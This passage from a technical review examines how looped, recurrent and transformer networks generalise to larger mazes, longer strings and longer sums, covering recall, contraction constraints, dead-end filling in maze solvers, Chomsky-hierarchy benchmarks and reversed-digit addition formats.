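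The researchers also interfered with networks while they were solving 13 by 13 mazes. Adding random noise to the state after the first iteration reduced the accuracy of networks without recall to 0%, while networks with recall still solved every maze, slightly more slowly. In another test, they ran a network on one maze for 50 iterations, then replaced its state with one from a different maze. Networks with recall returned to the correct route for their own maze at least 97% of the time. Networks without recall were bound to fail this test, because the state was their only record of the problem. The recovery of the networks with recall is more informative, because it means they keep using the problem to correct their state.

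McLeish and Tran-Thanh (2023), in *[Re] End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, repeated the study using 982 hours of GPU time. They obtained identical accuracy results with the code that Bansal and colleagues had released, but rerunning the same code can't show whether those results depend on unreported details of it. The original code for the tests that interfere with the network was not available, so they wrote their own, and their results on those tests differed.

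Recovery from another maze's state is an example of path independence, a network's tendency to reach the same final state wherever it starts. Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022), in *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*, studied it in equilibrium models, which take their answer from the steady state of a repeated computation. More path-independent models did better on harder instances. To check that a third factor didn't explain this correlation, the researchers also varied the training. Encouraging path independence improved accuracy on harder problems, and penalising it reduced accuracy.

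Path independence also predicted success on individual problems, provided that the model did well at the training difficulty. This suggests that an answer can be checked without knowing the solution by running the network from two different starting states and seeing whether the results agree. Agreement isn't proof, since the network could reach the same wrong answer from both states. A network also doesn't need to reach a fixed point to be correct. Knutson and colleagues found maze solvers that ended in a repeating cycle of states even when they had solved the maze.

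### Guaranteeing convergence

Recall makes convergence more likely but doesn't ensure it. Bear, Prügel-Bennett and Hare (2024), in *Rethinking Deep Thinking*, traced the remaining instability to growth in the state's values. In 30 recall networks trained on prefix sums, they found that the layers in the loop could typically enlarge their input. A small enlargement does little harm over 30 iterations, but over several hundred it can make the values overflow.

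Their solution was to make the loop a contraction, a function that always brings two states closer together. If G is the repeated step, x the problem, and φ and ψ any two different states, the condition is

‖G(φ, x) − G(ψ, x)‖ ≤ K ‖φ − ψ‖, with K < 1

where ‖ ‖ denotes distance and K is the Lipschitz constant. After m iterations, the distance between the two states is at most Kᵐ times what it was. All starting states must therefore approach a single fixed point, so a contraction is path-independent by construction. Recall is essential here, because without x in the formula that one fixed point would be the same for every problem.

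K must be low enough for the loop to converge, but high enough to give information time to cross a large problem. With K = 0.9, the gap between two states shrinks to less than 0.003% of its original size in 100 iterations, while with K = 0.99, 37% of it may remain. Bear and colleagues therefore aimed for a constant just below 1. They divided the parameters of each filter in the loop by a measure of how much the filter can stretch its input, and replaced the sums in the block with weighted averages.

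The guarantee may be weaker than it appears. The usual way to measure this stretching treats a filter's parameters as a flat table, which can underestimate how much the filter stretches an input when it slides along it. For example, a filter with three equal weights of 1/√3 has a norm of 1 by this measure, but it multiplies a long run of equal values by √3, or about 1.7. Bear and colleagues used this measure in their analysis of the older networks. If they also used it to set the constraint, the loop isn't guaranteed to be a contraction.

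The constraint still helps in practice. Bear and colleagues trained much smaller networks than Bansal and colleagues had, with 32 filters per layer instead of 400. On 512-bit strings, 28 of 30 networks with the constraint exceeded 90% accuracy, compared with only 2 of 30 recall networks of the same size. The constraint doesn't account for all of the improvement, because the new networks also used a different activation function (the simple non-linear step after each layer), which improved the older design on its own.

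The new method worked less well on mazes. Bear and colleagues found that constrained networks trained on 9 by 9 mazes often learned trivial solutions that failed on larger ones. They instead trained on 17 by 17 mazes and tested on 33 by 33, an extrapolation factor of just under 2, compared with 6.6 in the 2022 tests. In chess, the constrained networks reached the same limit as before.

They also applied the method to the travelling salesperson problem, which asks for a short tour through a set of cities. After training on 15 cities, the network's tours were 1.4 times as long as those of a simple rule that always visits the nearest remaining city. On 30 cities the ratio rose to 1.7, though the network's tours were still well under half the length of random ones. Even when a loop converges, its solution can evidently be mediocre.

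### Recall and normalisation in transformers

The networks so far are convolutional, so their filters force information to move gradually. Labovich asked what a looped transformer needs in order to settle on an answer. He began with loops without recall, in which each new state depends only on the previous one. He proved that, for almost all parameter settings, the fixed points of such a loop are isolated and countable. The problem determines only where the loop starts, so it can affect which fixed point the loop reaches but can't move the fixed points. With recall, each problem has its own fixed points, which can shift smoothly as the problem changes.

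This theorem alone doesn't rule out computing prefix sums without recall. There are 2⁵¹² possible answers for 512-bit strings, and a numbered list of fixed points could include one for each. Labovich also shows that as a loop without recall converges, the influence of its starting state on its final state shrinks exponentially. Training then provides hardly any information about how to map different problems to different answers.

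Labovich's networks without recall scored 0% on prefix sums, the hardest of his three tests because the problem size changes. His transformers describe each symbol with 256 numbers, so the state contains 8,192 numbers for a 32-bit string and 131,072 for a 512-bit string. A fixed point from training has too few entries for the longer string. On hard Sudoku and chess puzzles, where the size stays the same, networks without recall reached up to 8.5% and 17.2%, respectively.

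Differences in architecture and scoring may explain why Labovich measured 0% on 512-bit strings while Bansal and colleagues measured 11.3% for networks without recall. Bansal and colleagues scored these networks at their best iteration count, 171, whereas Labovich always read the answer after 500 iterations. A network that reaches the right answer and then changes it could be marked correct at 171 iterations and wrong at 500.

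Recall alone did not make every transformer stable, so Labovich also tested outer normalisation, which limits the size of the state after each iteration. The best looped model with it solved 34.7% of hard Sudoku puzzles, and the best without it solved 21.3%. In chess, the best score rose from 36.8% to 41.3% with normalisation, but the higher-scoring model also had about 40% more parameters. On prefix sums, models could reach high scores with or without normalisation. When Labovich removed it from Sudoku models that had already converged, their loops became strongly expansive, so it was evidently keeping the state stable.

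Fixed-depth transformers with 15 layers can be compared fairly with looped models only on chess. They scored 40.5% on hard chess puzzles, almost as much as the best looped model, even though they couldn't run for longer. They scored close to 0% on hard Sudoku, but they also got less than 4% of the easier puzzles right, so they had hardly learned the task. Labovich left them out of the 512-bit comparison because each layer could draw only on a window of five symbols, and 15 such layers can't carry a bit across the string.

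Results also depended heavily on the learning rate, the size of the adjustments during training. An architecture that allows a stable loop does not guarantee that training will produce one. One recall model with outer normalisation averaged 99.9% on 512-bit strings over ten seeds, but at a learning rate ten times higher, its average fell to 28.9%. The standard deviation at the higher rate was 47 points, which means that some seeds succeeded almost completely and most failed.

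### Stopping instead of settling

A network that can't keep its answer stable over further iterations might still be useful if it could stop at the right time. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PAR*, built such a system from a small pretrained language model by repeating its middle eight layers. The task is to track five objects as a list of moves swaps them between boxes. The task horizon is the number of moves, since each move acts on the result of the last. During training, the model had to give the position after one move at the first iteration, after two moves at the second, and so on. Training therefore used the intermediate states, which the 2021 suite doesn't supply.

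After training on at most 32 moves, the model was accurate at 512 moves if it stopped exactly on time, but its accuracy collapsed within a few more iterations. Wang and colleagues trained the same output layer to signal whether the work was complete. A single signal was unreliable, so the model used the first run of eight iterations in which at least six, including the first, signalled completion. It returned the answer from the first iteration of that run. With this rule it got all five positions right in 92.9% of cases, compared with 93.2% when the researchers gave it the number of iterations to run.

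The study also compared shared and separate layers on a version of the task with at most 16 moves in training and a question about one box. A fixed-depth model's accuracy fell halfway to chance at 1.6 times the training length. Using four copies of the middle layers, each with its own parameters, raised this to 1.8 times, and an ordinary looped model, trained with a varying number of iterations, reached just under 2. The full system was still accurate at 16 times the training length. Looping alone therefore improved this transformer's length generalisation very little, even with recall. A plausible reason is that attention, unlike narrow filters, doesn't force a network to spread the computation evenly over the iterations.

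The system also needed control over the size of its state. After every iteration, Wang and colleagues reset the state's size to what it had been after the first. Without this step, accuracy fell halfway to chance at 1.8 times the training length, even though the model still learned from the intermediate states. Bear and colleagues, Labovich, and Wang and colleagues all found, in three quite different kinds of network, that a loop extrapolates more reliably when something prevents its state from growing.

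Researchers disagree about whether a looped network should also learn to keep its final answer unchanged during extra iterations. In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, training the model to do this reduced accuracy at 512 moves to below 1%. They argue that the loop can't easily learn both to advance at every iteration and to keep the answer unchanged at the end. But another version trained to keep its answer, with further training on stretched position numbers, averaged 77% at the same length. On a task that requires following a chain of lookups in a table, keeping the answer through extra iterations worked better than stopping.

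## Mazes changed in ways other than size

The looped networks in the previous section solved mazes many times larger than any in training, but these mazes differed from the training mazes only in size. No maze in either set had a loop, and the start was apparently always a dead end. A high score on such mazes can't show whether a network relies on these features. Knutson and colleagues released a study of this question in October 2024 and revised it in July 2025.

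They tested two published solvers without further training. DT-Net, a looped network with recall and progressive loss, is the most accurate maze network from Bansal and colleagues. PI-Net is the most accurate of the equilibrium models that Anil, Pokle and colleagues trained to be path-independent. Both have about 780,000 parameters and learned from the same 50,000 mazes of 9 by 9 cells.

### Larger mazes, free starts and loops

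Knutson and colleagues first changed only the size of the mazes, testing 100 at each of ten sizes from 9 by 9 to 99 by 99. They kept the samples small because the largest mazes took hours of computing time. With 3,000 iterations, DT-Net solved every maze, up to an extrapolation factor of 11. PI-Net was nearly perfect on the smaller mazes but lost accuracy above 59 by 59.

PI-Net's score also depended on a setting unrelated to training. PI-Net finds its steady state with a numerical solver that stores earlier states, and the original code apparently stored at most 40. With that limit, PI-Net failed on every 49 by 49 maze. Knutson and colleagues raised the limit to 1,000, which required more memory.

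In the next test, the start could be any node, so it could have several open neighbours. On 9 by 9 mazes, the size used in training, DT-Net's accuracy fell from 1.00 to 0.72 and PI-Net's from 1.00 to 0.94. Scores from 100 mazes are uncertain by several points, but DT-Net's drop is far larger than that. DT-Net often failed on these mazes even though it could handle mazes 11 times as wide with the original type of start. The share of failures stayed roughly the same in larger mazes, and extra iterations didn't reduce it.

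The score of 0.72 probably understates the problem, because some starts drawn from all the nodes are still dead ends, and DT-Net had made no mistakes on those. It must have failed on more than 28% of the mazes whose start had several exits. Accuracy fell as the number of exits rose. Many errors were in the start cell or right next to it, though some answers lacked large parts of the route.

Finally, the researchers used the percolation setting to open extra walls, which adds loops. Both solvers' accuracy fell rapidly, and almost identically, as percolation rose above zero. DT-Net's answers stopped changing after 30 iterations, so running it for longer didn't help. Its wrong answers still showed the loops in white, as if they were part of the route.

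### Dead-end filling

Dead-end filling, a simple maze-solving procedure, characteristically leaves loops in the answer. It fills in every node that has only one open neighbour, except the start and the end, and repeats this until none are left to fill. The nodes still open are the answer. In the following maze of nine nodes, the lines are passages, the start is A and the end is I.

```
A - B - C
    |
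D   E - F
|   |   |
G - H   I
```

| Round | Nodes filled | Nodes still open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | C, D | A, B, E, F, G, H, I |
| 2 | G | A, B, E, F, H, I |
| 3 | H | A, B, E, F, I |

G can't be removed in the first round because its neighbour D is still open. Removing D makes G a dead end, and removing G then makes H one. After the third round, only the route remains. Each round requires only a count of each node's open neighbours, not a distance or a view of the whole maze, which suits the small filters of a convolutional network.

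Suppose there is also an opening between D and E. D, G and H each have two open neighbours, so the procedure fills C and then stops. The loop through E, D, G and H stays in the answer, although following it only leads back to E. If the extra opening is between H and I instead, there are two equally short ways from E to I, and the procedure keeps both.

Dead-end filling fails on every maze with a loop, even if the loop is far from the route. Each node on a loop has two open neighbours on it, so none of them ever becomes a dead end. The method's accuracy is therefore the share of mazes without a loop. A 9 by 9 maze has 16 closed walls that percolation can open, so at percolation p this share is (1 − p)¹⁶, which is 44% at p = 0.05 and 19% at p = 0.1. In a 59 by 59 maze, with 841 closed walls, even p = 0.01 leaves only about one maze in 4,700 without a loop. A network that fills dead ends would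 lose accuracy very quickly as percolation rises, and further iterations couldn't correct its answers.

### How closely DT-Net follows the procedure

To test the resemblance, Knutson and colleagues ran dead-end filling on about 143,000 mazes of various sizes and percolation values and compared its output with DT-Net's. The two matched on 98.8% of the mazes, including mazes that both got wrong. Matches on loop-free mazes are weak evidence, because any successful solver would give the one correct answer. The looped mazes are better evidence, because a solver can get a maze wrong in many ways and DT-Net nearly always made exactly the same errors as dead-end filling.

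PI-Net matched the procedure much less often, but even a few differing pixels counted as a mismatch. Its answers usually looked like those of dead-end filling with some white stretches missing. The researchers concluded that PI-Net had learned to approximate the same procedure, but less successfully.

The free-start results don't fit this account. If the start in the example above is E instead of A, dead-end filling removes A, C and D, then B and G, then H, which leaves the correct route from E through F to I. Dead-end filling works from any start in a loop-free maze because it never fills the start, however many exits the start has. DT-Net failed on 28 of 100 free-start mazes. Knutson and colleagues therefore conclude that it "partially" learned an algorithm, and say that it emulates dead-end filling at least when the start is a dead end.

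Earlier work had suggested that such networks fill dead ends. In February 2023, a researcher working with the AI safety organisation FAR AI trained the network design of Bansal and colleagues on 9 by 9 mazes, ran it on a 33 by 33 maze and plotted its output at each of 40 iterations. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* reports that the network marks the start and end as positive and the dead ends as negative, and that both marks spread along the corridors, pausing at each junction until only one branch is left. The researcher inferred this from the plots before learning that the procedure had a name. *Understanding mesa optimization using toy models* describes the same behaviour in a recurrent network trained on maze images.

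These observations concern the order of the steps, which comparing final answers can't establish. But they are rougher evidence, because the account in the FAR AI post relies on reading the plots for a single maze by eye. Knutson and colleagues also cite *Algorithm Design for Learned Algorithms* (Schwarzschild, McLeish and colleagues, 2023) for some evidence that DT-Net's intermediate states match those of dead-end filling.

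The spreading marks may explain the free-start failures. A positive mark spreading from a dead-end start can only follow the route, because the start has no other exit. From a start with three exits, it could also spread into two wrong corridors. This would explain errors next to the start and lower accuracy with more exits, but not answers that lack large parts of the route. Knutson and colleagues found no clear pattern in the failures, so this explanation is only a guess.

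A network may learn dead-end filling rather than search for the shortest route because, as the FAR AI post points out, a loop-free maze has only one route, so there is nothing to compare. The training also rewarded good answers after a random number of iterations, which favours a quick method. Dead-end filling works on all the dead ends at once, so the number of rounds depends on the deepest side branch.

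### Adding loops to the training data

Neither solver was trained on mazes with loops, so their failure on loops is not very surprising. To see whether different data would help, Knutson and colleagues trained new networks on 9 by 9 mazes with percolation values between 0 and 0.99. They trained DT-Net again and replaced PI-Net, whose training code was hard to adapt, with a simpler equilibrium model called IT-Net. They tested each network on 1,000 mazes for every combination of size and percolation.

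Raising the training percolation to just 0.01 greatly increased overall accuracy, especially for DT-Net. With 16 closed walls per maze, this value puts a loop in about 15% of the training mazes. Some of the gain was to be expected, because most of the test mazes had loops and the new training data resembled them more closely.

In his thesis, *Generalizing with neural networks on mazes*, Knutson (2025) takes the jump as a sign that the network switched to a different algorithm. In the paper, the researchers say only that a switch is possible. They describe any new algorithm as only approximate, and they could not identify one. The networks trained on loops also gave less consistent answers than the original DT-Net, so their answers were harder to match to any procedure.

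A method that handles loops must track more than dead-end filling does. *Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000x Faster than Looped Models* (2026) explains that choosing between the two sides of a loop requires comparing their distances to the goal. The paper's basic model cannot store distances, and it solved none of the test mazes in Maze-Hard, a set of 30 by 30 mazes with loops. With an added hidden layer, which settles into values resembling distances, the model solved 99.9%.

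Training on mazes with more loops raised overall accuracy but weakened extrapolation to larger mazes. DT-Net trained on loop-free mazes still solved larger loop-free mazes perfectly. Networks trained on mazes with loops did worse as the test mazes differed more from the training mazes in size or percolation. The effect of size is hard to isolate for any one of these networks, because a larger maze at the same percolation also has more loops. But those extra loops can't explain why networks trained on mazes with more loops extrapolated less well than others given the same tests.

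Ambiguous training labels may have contributed, since a maze with loops can have several shortest routes. A 5 by 5 lattice with no walls between cells has 70 shortest routes between opposite corners, and training against a single stored route would penalise a network for choosing any of the others. The problem is much worse in Maze-Hard, where *Tiny Recursive Message Passing* (2026) reports that one maze can have between ten thousand and ten billion equally short paths. *Reasoning with Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) notes that models trained on this set learn to match the path chosen by A*, a standard search algorithm, rather than to find any shortest path.

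DT-Net and IT-Net generalised about equally well despite their different designs and training methods. Knutson and colleagues take this to mean that the variety of the training data matters more than the choice of network. However, among networks trained only on mazes without loops, IT-Net handled looped mazes better than either DT-Net or a 30-layer fixed-depth network.

### Correct answers without a fixed point

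Bansal and colleagues had attributed their networks' success to convergence on a fixed point. To check this, Knutson and colleagues ran both original solvers for 3,400 iterations on mazes that had no loops and started at a dead end, then examined the last 400 states. PI-Net reached a fixed point on every maze, but DT-Net rarely did. The counts below are for 100 mazes of each size.

| Final behaviour of DT-Net | 9 by 9 | 19 by 19 | 29 by 29 | 39 by 39 | 49 by 49 | 59 by 59 |
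|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed point | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two-point cycle | 79 | 88 | 95 | 100 | 98 | 98 |
| Two-loop cycle | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Other | 6 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a two-point cycle, the network alternates between two states for ever. Each iteration changes the state by the same amount, so the change levels off above zero. In a two-loop cycle, the state jumps back and forth between two rings and also moves around them.

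The researchers classified these patterns with topological data analysis, which describes the shape of a cloud of points. They treated each state as a point, joined points closer together than some threshold, and counted the clusters and rings. To avoid depending on one threshold, they counted only features that persisted over a range of thresholds. A fixed point gives one cluster and no ring, a two-point cycle gives two clusters, and a two-loop cycle gives two clusters and two rings.

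DT-Net can be correct without settling because its output layers turn many different states into the same image. If both states in a cycle produce the right route, the network can stop on either and still be correct. PI-Net reached a fixed point on all the 69 by 69 mazes but didn't solve all of them, so settling doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. Knutson and colleagues found no correlation between a network's final behaviour and its accuracy.

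A common rule is to stop iterating once the state changes by less than some small amount, but a network in a two-point cycle would never meet that condition. Some training methods for equilibrium models also assume a fixed point exists.

### A different rule that fits the training data

Knutson and colleagues suggest that the failures on loops may be a case of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system remains competent in new conditions but pursues a different goal from the intended one because the two goals coincided in training. Here the intended rule is to mark a shortest route, and the learned rule is roughly to remove everything that leads to a dead end. The two rules always give the same answer on loop-free mazes, so a network cannot learn from them which rule is intended, however many it is trained on. The researchers wonder whether these networks learn the simplest algorithm that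 fits their training data.

The description fits mazes with loops better than mazes whose start has several exits. On a looped maze, DT-Net carries out the wrong procedure almost perfectly. When the start has several exits, the same procedure would give the right answer, but DT-Net often fails to carry it out. This failure looks more like an ordinary loss of competence on unfamiliar inputs.

It is also debatable whether filling dead ends counts as having a goal. The FAR AI post came out of a search for networks that learn to plan. It says the maze network is technically a learned optimiser, since it can connect any two points, but that its range of goals is too narrow to make it useful for studying more capable systems.

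The loop test is arguably unfair, because nothing in the training examples indicated that a route should be the shortest, or that the answer should contain only one route when several exist. The free-start test is harder to criticise on these grounds, because the maze still has exactly one route and the task is the same. But the training data included no examples of how to treat a start with several exits, and a critic could object in a similar way to almost any change, including a change of size. Knutson and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have not agreed on which changes are reasonable, or on what it means to learn an algorithm. They suspect that their findings apply to similar tasks, but they tested only mazes.

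### Other changes of structure

*When Intermediate Supervision Doesn’t Help* reports an attempt to teach recurrent convolutional networks the steps of search strategies modelled on classical algorithms, instead of leaving the networks to find an algorithm themselves. The networks reproduced the strategies at test time on familiar kinds of maze, but they generalised less well than networks trained only on final answers. Their performance collapsed on mazes with a different structure, whichever strategy they had learned.

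Researchers can also change the structure of a maze without adding loops by using a different generator. *Performative Thinking?* (2025) does this with models that write a chain of thought. All the training mazes come from Wilson's algorithm. The test mazes include some from depth-first search, which produces long corridors, and some from Kruskal's algorithm, which opens walls at random between unconnected parts of the maze.

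*2D Spatial Reasoning with Adaptive Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) trained a looped network, in which each cell updates its state from the cells around it, on the 30 by 30 mazes of Maze-Hard. It then tested the network on 1,000 mazes from a new generator, a variant of Prim's algorithm. These mazes were the same size but had different wall densities and corridor shapes. The network found a valid path in all of them and a shortest path in 99.4%.

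That result doesn't contradict DT-Net's failures, because the training mazes already contained loops. Prim's algorithm in its usual form produces mazes without loops, so the change was probably from several possible routes to one. A solver that can choose between routes should handle a maze with a single route more easily, whereas DT-Net had to go from mazes with one route to mazes with several.

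## Longer strings and longer numbers as tests of transformers and recurrent networks

Most comparisons of transformers with classical recurrent networks use strings of symbols or written numbers, not mazes. A short program can compute the right answer for inputs of any length, and the simplest tasks need almost no memory. Recurrent networks usually extrapolate better on these tests. On addition problems, however, much of the progress with transformers came from changing how the numbers are written.

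### Fifteen tasks grouped by memory

Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, trained 20,910 models on 15 tasks. The Chomsky hierarchy ranks formal languages (sets of strings that obey a rule) by the kind of memory a machine needs to handle them. Regular tasks need only a fixed number of internal states, such as two for parity. Context-free tasks, such as reversing a string, need a stack, from which the machine can remove only the item it added last. Context-sensitive tasks, such as writing a string out twice, need a tape that the machine can read and change at any point.

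The training strings had 1 to 40 symbols and the test strings had 41 to 500, up to 12.5 times the longest training length. The score is per-position accuracy averaged over all the test lengths, for the best of ten seeds, and the threshold for success is 90%. The researchers compared a plain recurrent network, an LSTM (a recurrent network with gates that control what its memory keeps), recurrent networks with an added stack or tape, and a transformer. The transformer's score is the best from five options for positional encoding, including none. The table gives scores in per cent for eight of the tasks.

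| Task | Class | Plain recurrent | LSTM | With stack | With tape | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do the first and last symbols match? | Regular | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 96.4 |
| Parity | Regular | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 52.0 |
| Arithmetic modulo five | Regular | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 24.2 |
| Position on a circle after a series of moves | Regular | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 61.9 |
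| Reverse a string | Context-free | 62.0 | 60.9 | 100 | 100 | 62.3 |
| Write a string twice | Context-sensitive | 50.3 | 57.6 | 52.8 | 100 | 52.8 |
| Binary addition | Context-sensitive | 50.3 | 55.5 | 52.7 | 100 | 54.3 |
| Sort symbols of five kinds | Context-sensitive | 27.9 | 99.3 | 78.1 | 70.7 | 91.9 |

Chance accuracy is 20% for modular arithmetic, the circle task and sorting, and 50% for the rest. The plain recurrent network solved all four regular tasks and no others. With a stack, it also solved three context-free tasks, and with a tape instead, it solved all of these plus four context-sensitive tasks. No network could multiply binary numbers, take square roots or solve equations. The transformer passed only two of the 15 tasks, comparing the first and last symbols (Even Pairs) and sorting. Every network had the same kind of training data in the same format, so these differences come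 from the architecture.

Delétang and colleagues suspect that positional encodings cause transformers to fail on longer strings, because those strings produce encoding values that never occurred in training. In one transformer, the first layer's activity looked much the same for strings of 40 and 50 symbols but completely different for 150. Positional encodings can't be the whole explanation, since the transformer also failed without them. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) reports a more direct check, in which randomly shifting the position numbers during training, so that they covered every position in the test, improved accuracy on longer strings but did not make it perfect. Transformers in that study extrapolated when they wrote out intermediate steps and had a built-in preference for recent symbols.

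### Recognising strings instead of transforming them

The Chomsky hierarchy classifies machines that accept or reject a string, but the networks in the 2022 study turned one string into another. Delétang and colleagues chose this format because a network that learns to accept and reject also needs examples of wrong strings, and there is no general method for producing good ones. In *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* (2024), Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues proposed such a method and tested a plain recurrent network, an LSTM and a transformer on 18 languages.

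Half of their strings belong to the language and half don't. Some of the wrong strings are random, which often makes them too easy to reject. For example, one language contains only the strings 01, 0101, 010101 and so on, and a long random string almost always breaks this pattern within a few symbols. The researchers therefore made other wrong strings by inserting, deleting or replacing a few symbols in a correct one, usually one or two. On the two languages where they measured this, these near misses were the hardest for the transformer, even though it had trained on many of them.

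The training set had 10,000 strings of 0 to 40 symbols, and the test set had 5,010 strings of 0 to 500 symbols. About 8% of the test lengths were inside the training range. The metric was the share of strings the network classified correctly, so random guessing would score 50%.

The parity results agree with the earlier study. The transformer averaged 56% over ten runs and the LSTM 90%. On Even Pairs, the order reversed, with the transformer averaging 99%, the LSTM 83% and the plain recurrent network 60%. Recurrent networks can still do the task, since the best of 40 runs with each architecture reached 100% in a second set of experiments. Delétang and colleagues' main scores were also for the best run, while Butoi and colleagues' averages include failed runs, so the change of metric may explain part of the reversal.

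A network can also score highly without computing the answer. Delétang and colleagues' plain recurrent network scored 50.3%, which is chance, when it had to produce the sum of two binary numbers. The best recurrent networks scored 92% at judging whether a written sum was correct, but their only mistakes were accepting well-formed sums with wrong answers. A network that checked the format and ignored the arithmetic would make the same mistakes, so the networks that scored 92% may be no better at addition than the one that scored 50.3%.

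Researchers use validation strings to decide when to stop training and which version of a network to keep. In the second set of experiments, these strings had up to 80 symbols, compared with up to 40 in the first. The networks never trained on the longer strings, but the researchers selected networks partly for doing well on them. Butoi and colleagues treat the first set as a test of what an architecture tends to learn and the second as a test of what it can learn. Even when selected using longer strings, the best transformer reached only 60% on parity, while both recurrent networks reached 100%.

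### The same running sums in two places

Parity is the smallest case of state tracking, which means keeping track of something as it goes through a series of changes. Ebrahimi and colleagues studied a larger family of these tasks, in which a model adds a series of numbers and keeps the remainder after division by m, for values of m from 2 to 100. They trained models on sequences of up to 5, 10, 20 or 30 numbers, then tested them at twice the longest training length.

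The researchers gave the correct answers in three formats. In the first, the answer contained only the final remainder. In the second, the network read the whole input and then wrote out every running remainder as a chain of thought. In the third, called aligned supervision, it wrote each running remainder immediately after the number that produced it. The table shows results for m = 5, for networks trained on up to 20 numbers and tested on 40. Accuracy is scaled so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The dense state-space model is a recurrent network in which each input symbol selects the matrix that updates the memory.

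| Supervision | Transformer | LSTM | Dense state-space model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 0.01 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Chain of thought | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Aligned | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The training format can determine how well a recurrent network does. Aligned supervision and chain of thought contain the same running remainders, but a chain of thought starts only after the input has ended, so the network must go back to the first number, and its memory is too small to hold the whole sequence. The transformer stayed close to chance at double length in every setting. Within the training range, it learned this task from about 1,700 examples with chain of thought but needed about 2 million with aligned supervision, and it never learned the task from final answers alone.

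The transformer's scores are hard to interpret because the model follows the design of GPT-2, an early language model that normally learns a separate vector for each position. If the researchers kept that feature, training never adjusted the vectors for half the positions in the test, which could make the model fail regardless of the rule it had learned.

Their other measurement avoids this objection because it stays inside the training range. They compared the number of examples a network needs to learn all lengths together with the number it needs to learn each length separately:

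κ = (N₂ + N₃ + … + N_L) / N_joint

Here Nₙ is the smallest training set from which a new network learns sequences of length n alone, and N_joint is the smallest from which one network learns all lengths from 2 to L. The sharing factor κ is well above 1 if the network uses the same step at every length, because examples of one length then help it learn the others. For the transformer with chain of thought, κ was 0.28, so learning all the lengths together took more than three times as many examples as learning them separately. The recurrent networks had high sharing factors in the two formats in which they extrapolated, and a factor of about 1 with chain of thought, where they didn't.

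With aligned supervision, the LSTM learned parity for all lengths up to 30 from two training strings, whereas the transformer needed about 11,700. A network that learns a separate solution for each length has no solution for longer strings.

### Combining symbols in pairs

A recurrent network's weakness is the long path from the start of the input to the answer. In a string of 500 symbols, the memory has to retain the first symbol through 499 updates. *Length Generalization with Log-Depth Recurrent Units* (Pert, Alrajeh and Russo, 2026) shortened this path with the pairwise method that also works for parity. The network turns each symbol into a vector and merges neighbouring vectors in rounds until one is left. It uses the same parameters in every round, so it is a looped network whose number of iterations grows with the logarithm of the string's length.

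Merging in pairs gives the same result as reading from left to right only if the merging operation ∘ is associative, which means that

(a ∘ b) ∘ c = a ∘ (b ∘ c)

Addition, unlike subtraction, is associative. Pert and colleagues built the operation around a sum, with gates that control how much each vector contributes, so it starts out close to associative but doesn't have to stay that way. Every regular task has an associative operation that solves it perfectly, because strings fall into a finite number of classes and the class of two joined strings depends only on the classes of the parts. For parity, the classes are "odd" and "even".

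The researchers trained the network on strings of 1 to 40 symbols and tested it on strings of 41 to 500, with 512 strings at each length. The score is the share of strings answered correctly, averaged over three seeds. The network scored 100% on 18 of 21 regular tasks. The other three involved brackets nested up to 6, 8 or 12 deep, and the network scored 98.5%, 98.1% and 96.0% on them, respectively. Short strings rarely contain the combinations that deep nesting needs. When the researchers raised the longest training length to 100 and kept the architecture the same, accuracy on all three rose to at least 99.9%, so the gain came from the data.

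The other networks trained on the same lengths with the same settings. Two kinds of transformer, one with positions drawn at random from a wider range, scored 49.9% on parity, no better than guessing. But the version with random positions scored 98.7% on the deepest brackets, more than the new network. The plain recurrent network scored 100% on parity but averaged between 61% and 99% on tasks where the first few symbols determine the answer and the rest are irrelevant, as one would expect if the long path is the problem. The LSTM averaged 60.3% on the circle task, where Delétang and colleagues' best LSTM had scored 100%.

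An associative operation alone isn't enough. A plain sum is exactly associative, but in this design it scored only 32.6% on modular arithmetic, compared with 100% for the gated version. The network's advantage over transformers on regular tasks clearly comes from its architecture, but that architecture suits those tasks unusually well. On ListOps, whose nested list operations go beyond regular languages, every model lost accuracy on sequences longer than those in training, and two older tree-shaped networks did better overall.

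Researchers have also tried to predict which tasks a transformer can extend to longer inputs, using the RASP-L conjecture and the related formal language C-RASP. Addition is a useful case because small changes in how the problem is written turn failure into success.

### Why addition is hard

A language model writes from left to right, so in ordinary notation it has to begin the answer to a sum with the most significant digit. That digit can depend on all the digits being added. For instance, 44,444 + 55,555 is 99,999, but adding 1 to the first number makes the answer 100,000. The carry from the last digit changes every digit of the answer, so the model would have to work it out before writing anything.

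Writing the digits in reverse removes most of this difficulty. The model starts with the units, and each digit of the answer depends only on two digits and a carry of 0 or 1. There are only 200 such combinations, and a network can learn them all from short sums.

The model still has to find the two digits that belong together. If both numbers have n digits, the matching digits are n + 1 symbols apart, counting the plus sign. The distance is 41 for 40-digit numbers and 101 for 100-digit numbers. A model that has learned to look 41 places back will therefore pick the wrong digit in a longer sum. The table shows two ways to rewrite 276 + 348 = 624.

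| Format | Text that the model reads and writes |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 276 + 348 = 624 |
| Reversed | 672 + 843 = 426 |
| Reversed, with index hints | a6b7c2 + a8b4c3 = a4b2c6 |

Index hints put the same letter in front of digits that belong in the same column. The model can find the tens digits by looking for the letter b instead of measuring a distance. The hints make both the question and the answer about twice as long.

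### From 40 digits to 100

Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024) combined these formats with several positional encodings in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*. They trained a 25-million-parameter transformer on sums of 1 to 40 digits, then measured its exact-match accuracy on sums of up to 100 digits, with 1,000 sums at each length. The best of ten runs got more than 98% of 100-digit sums right, an extrapolation factor of 2.5. The best earlier transformer in their comparison had reached 1.5.

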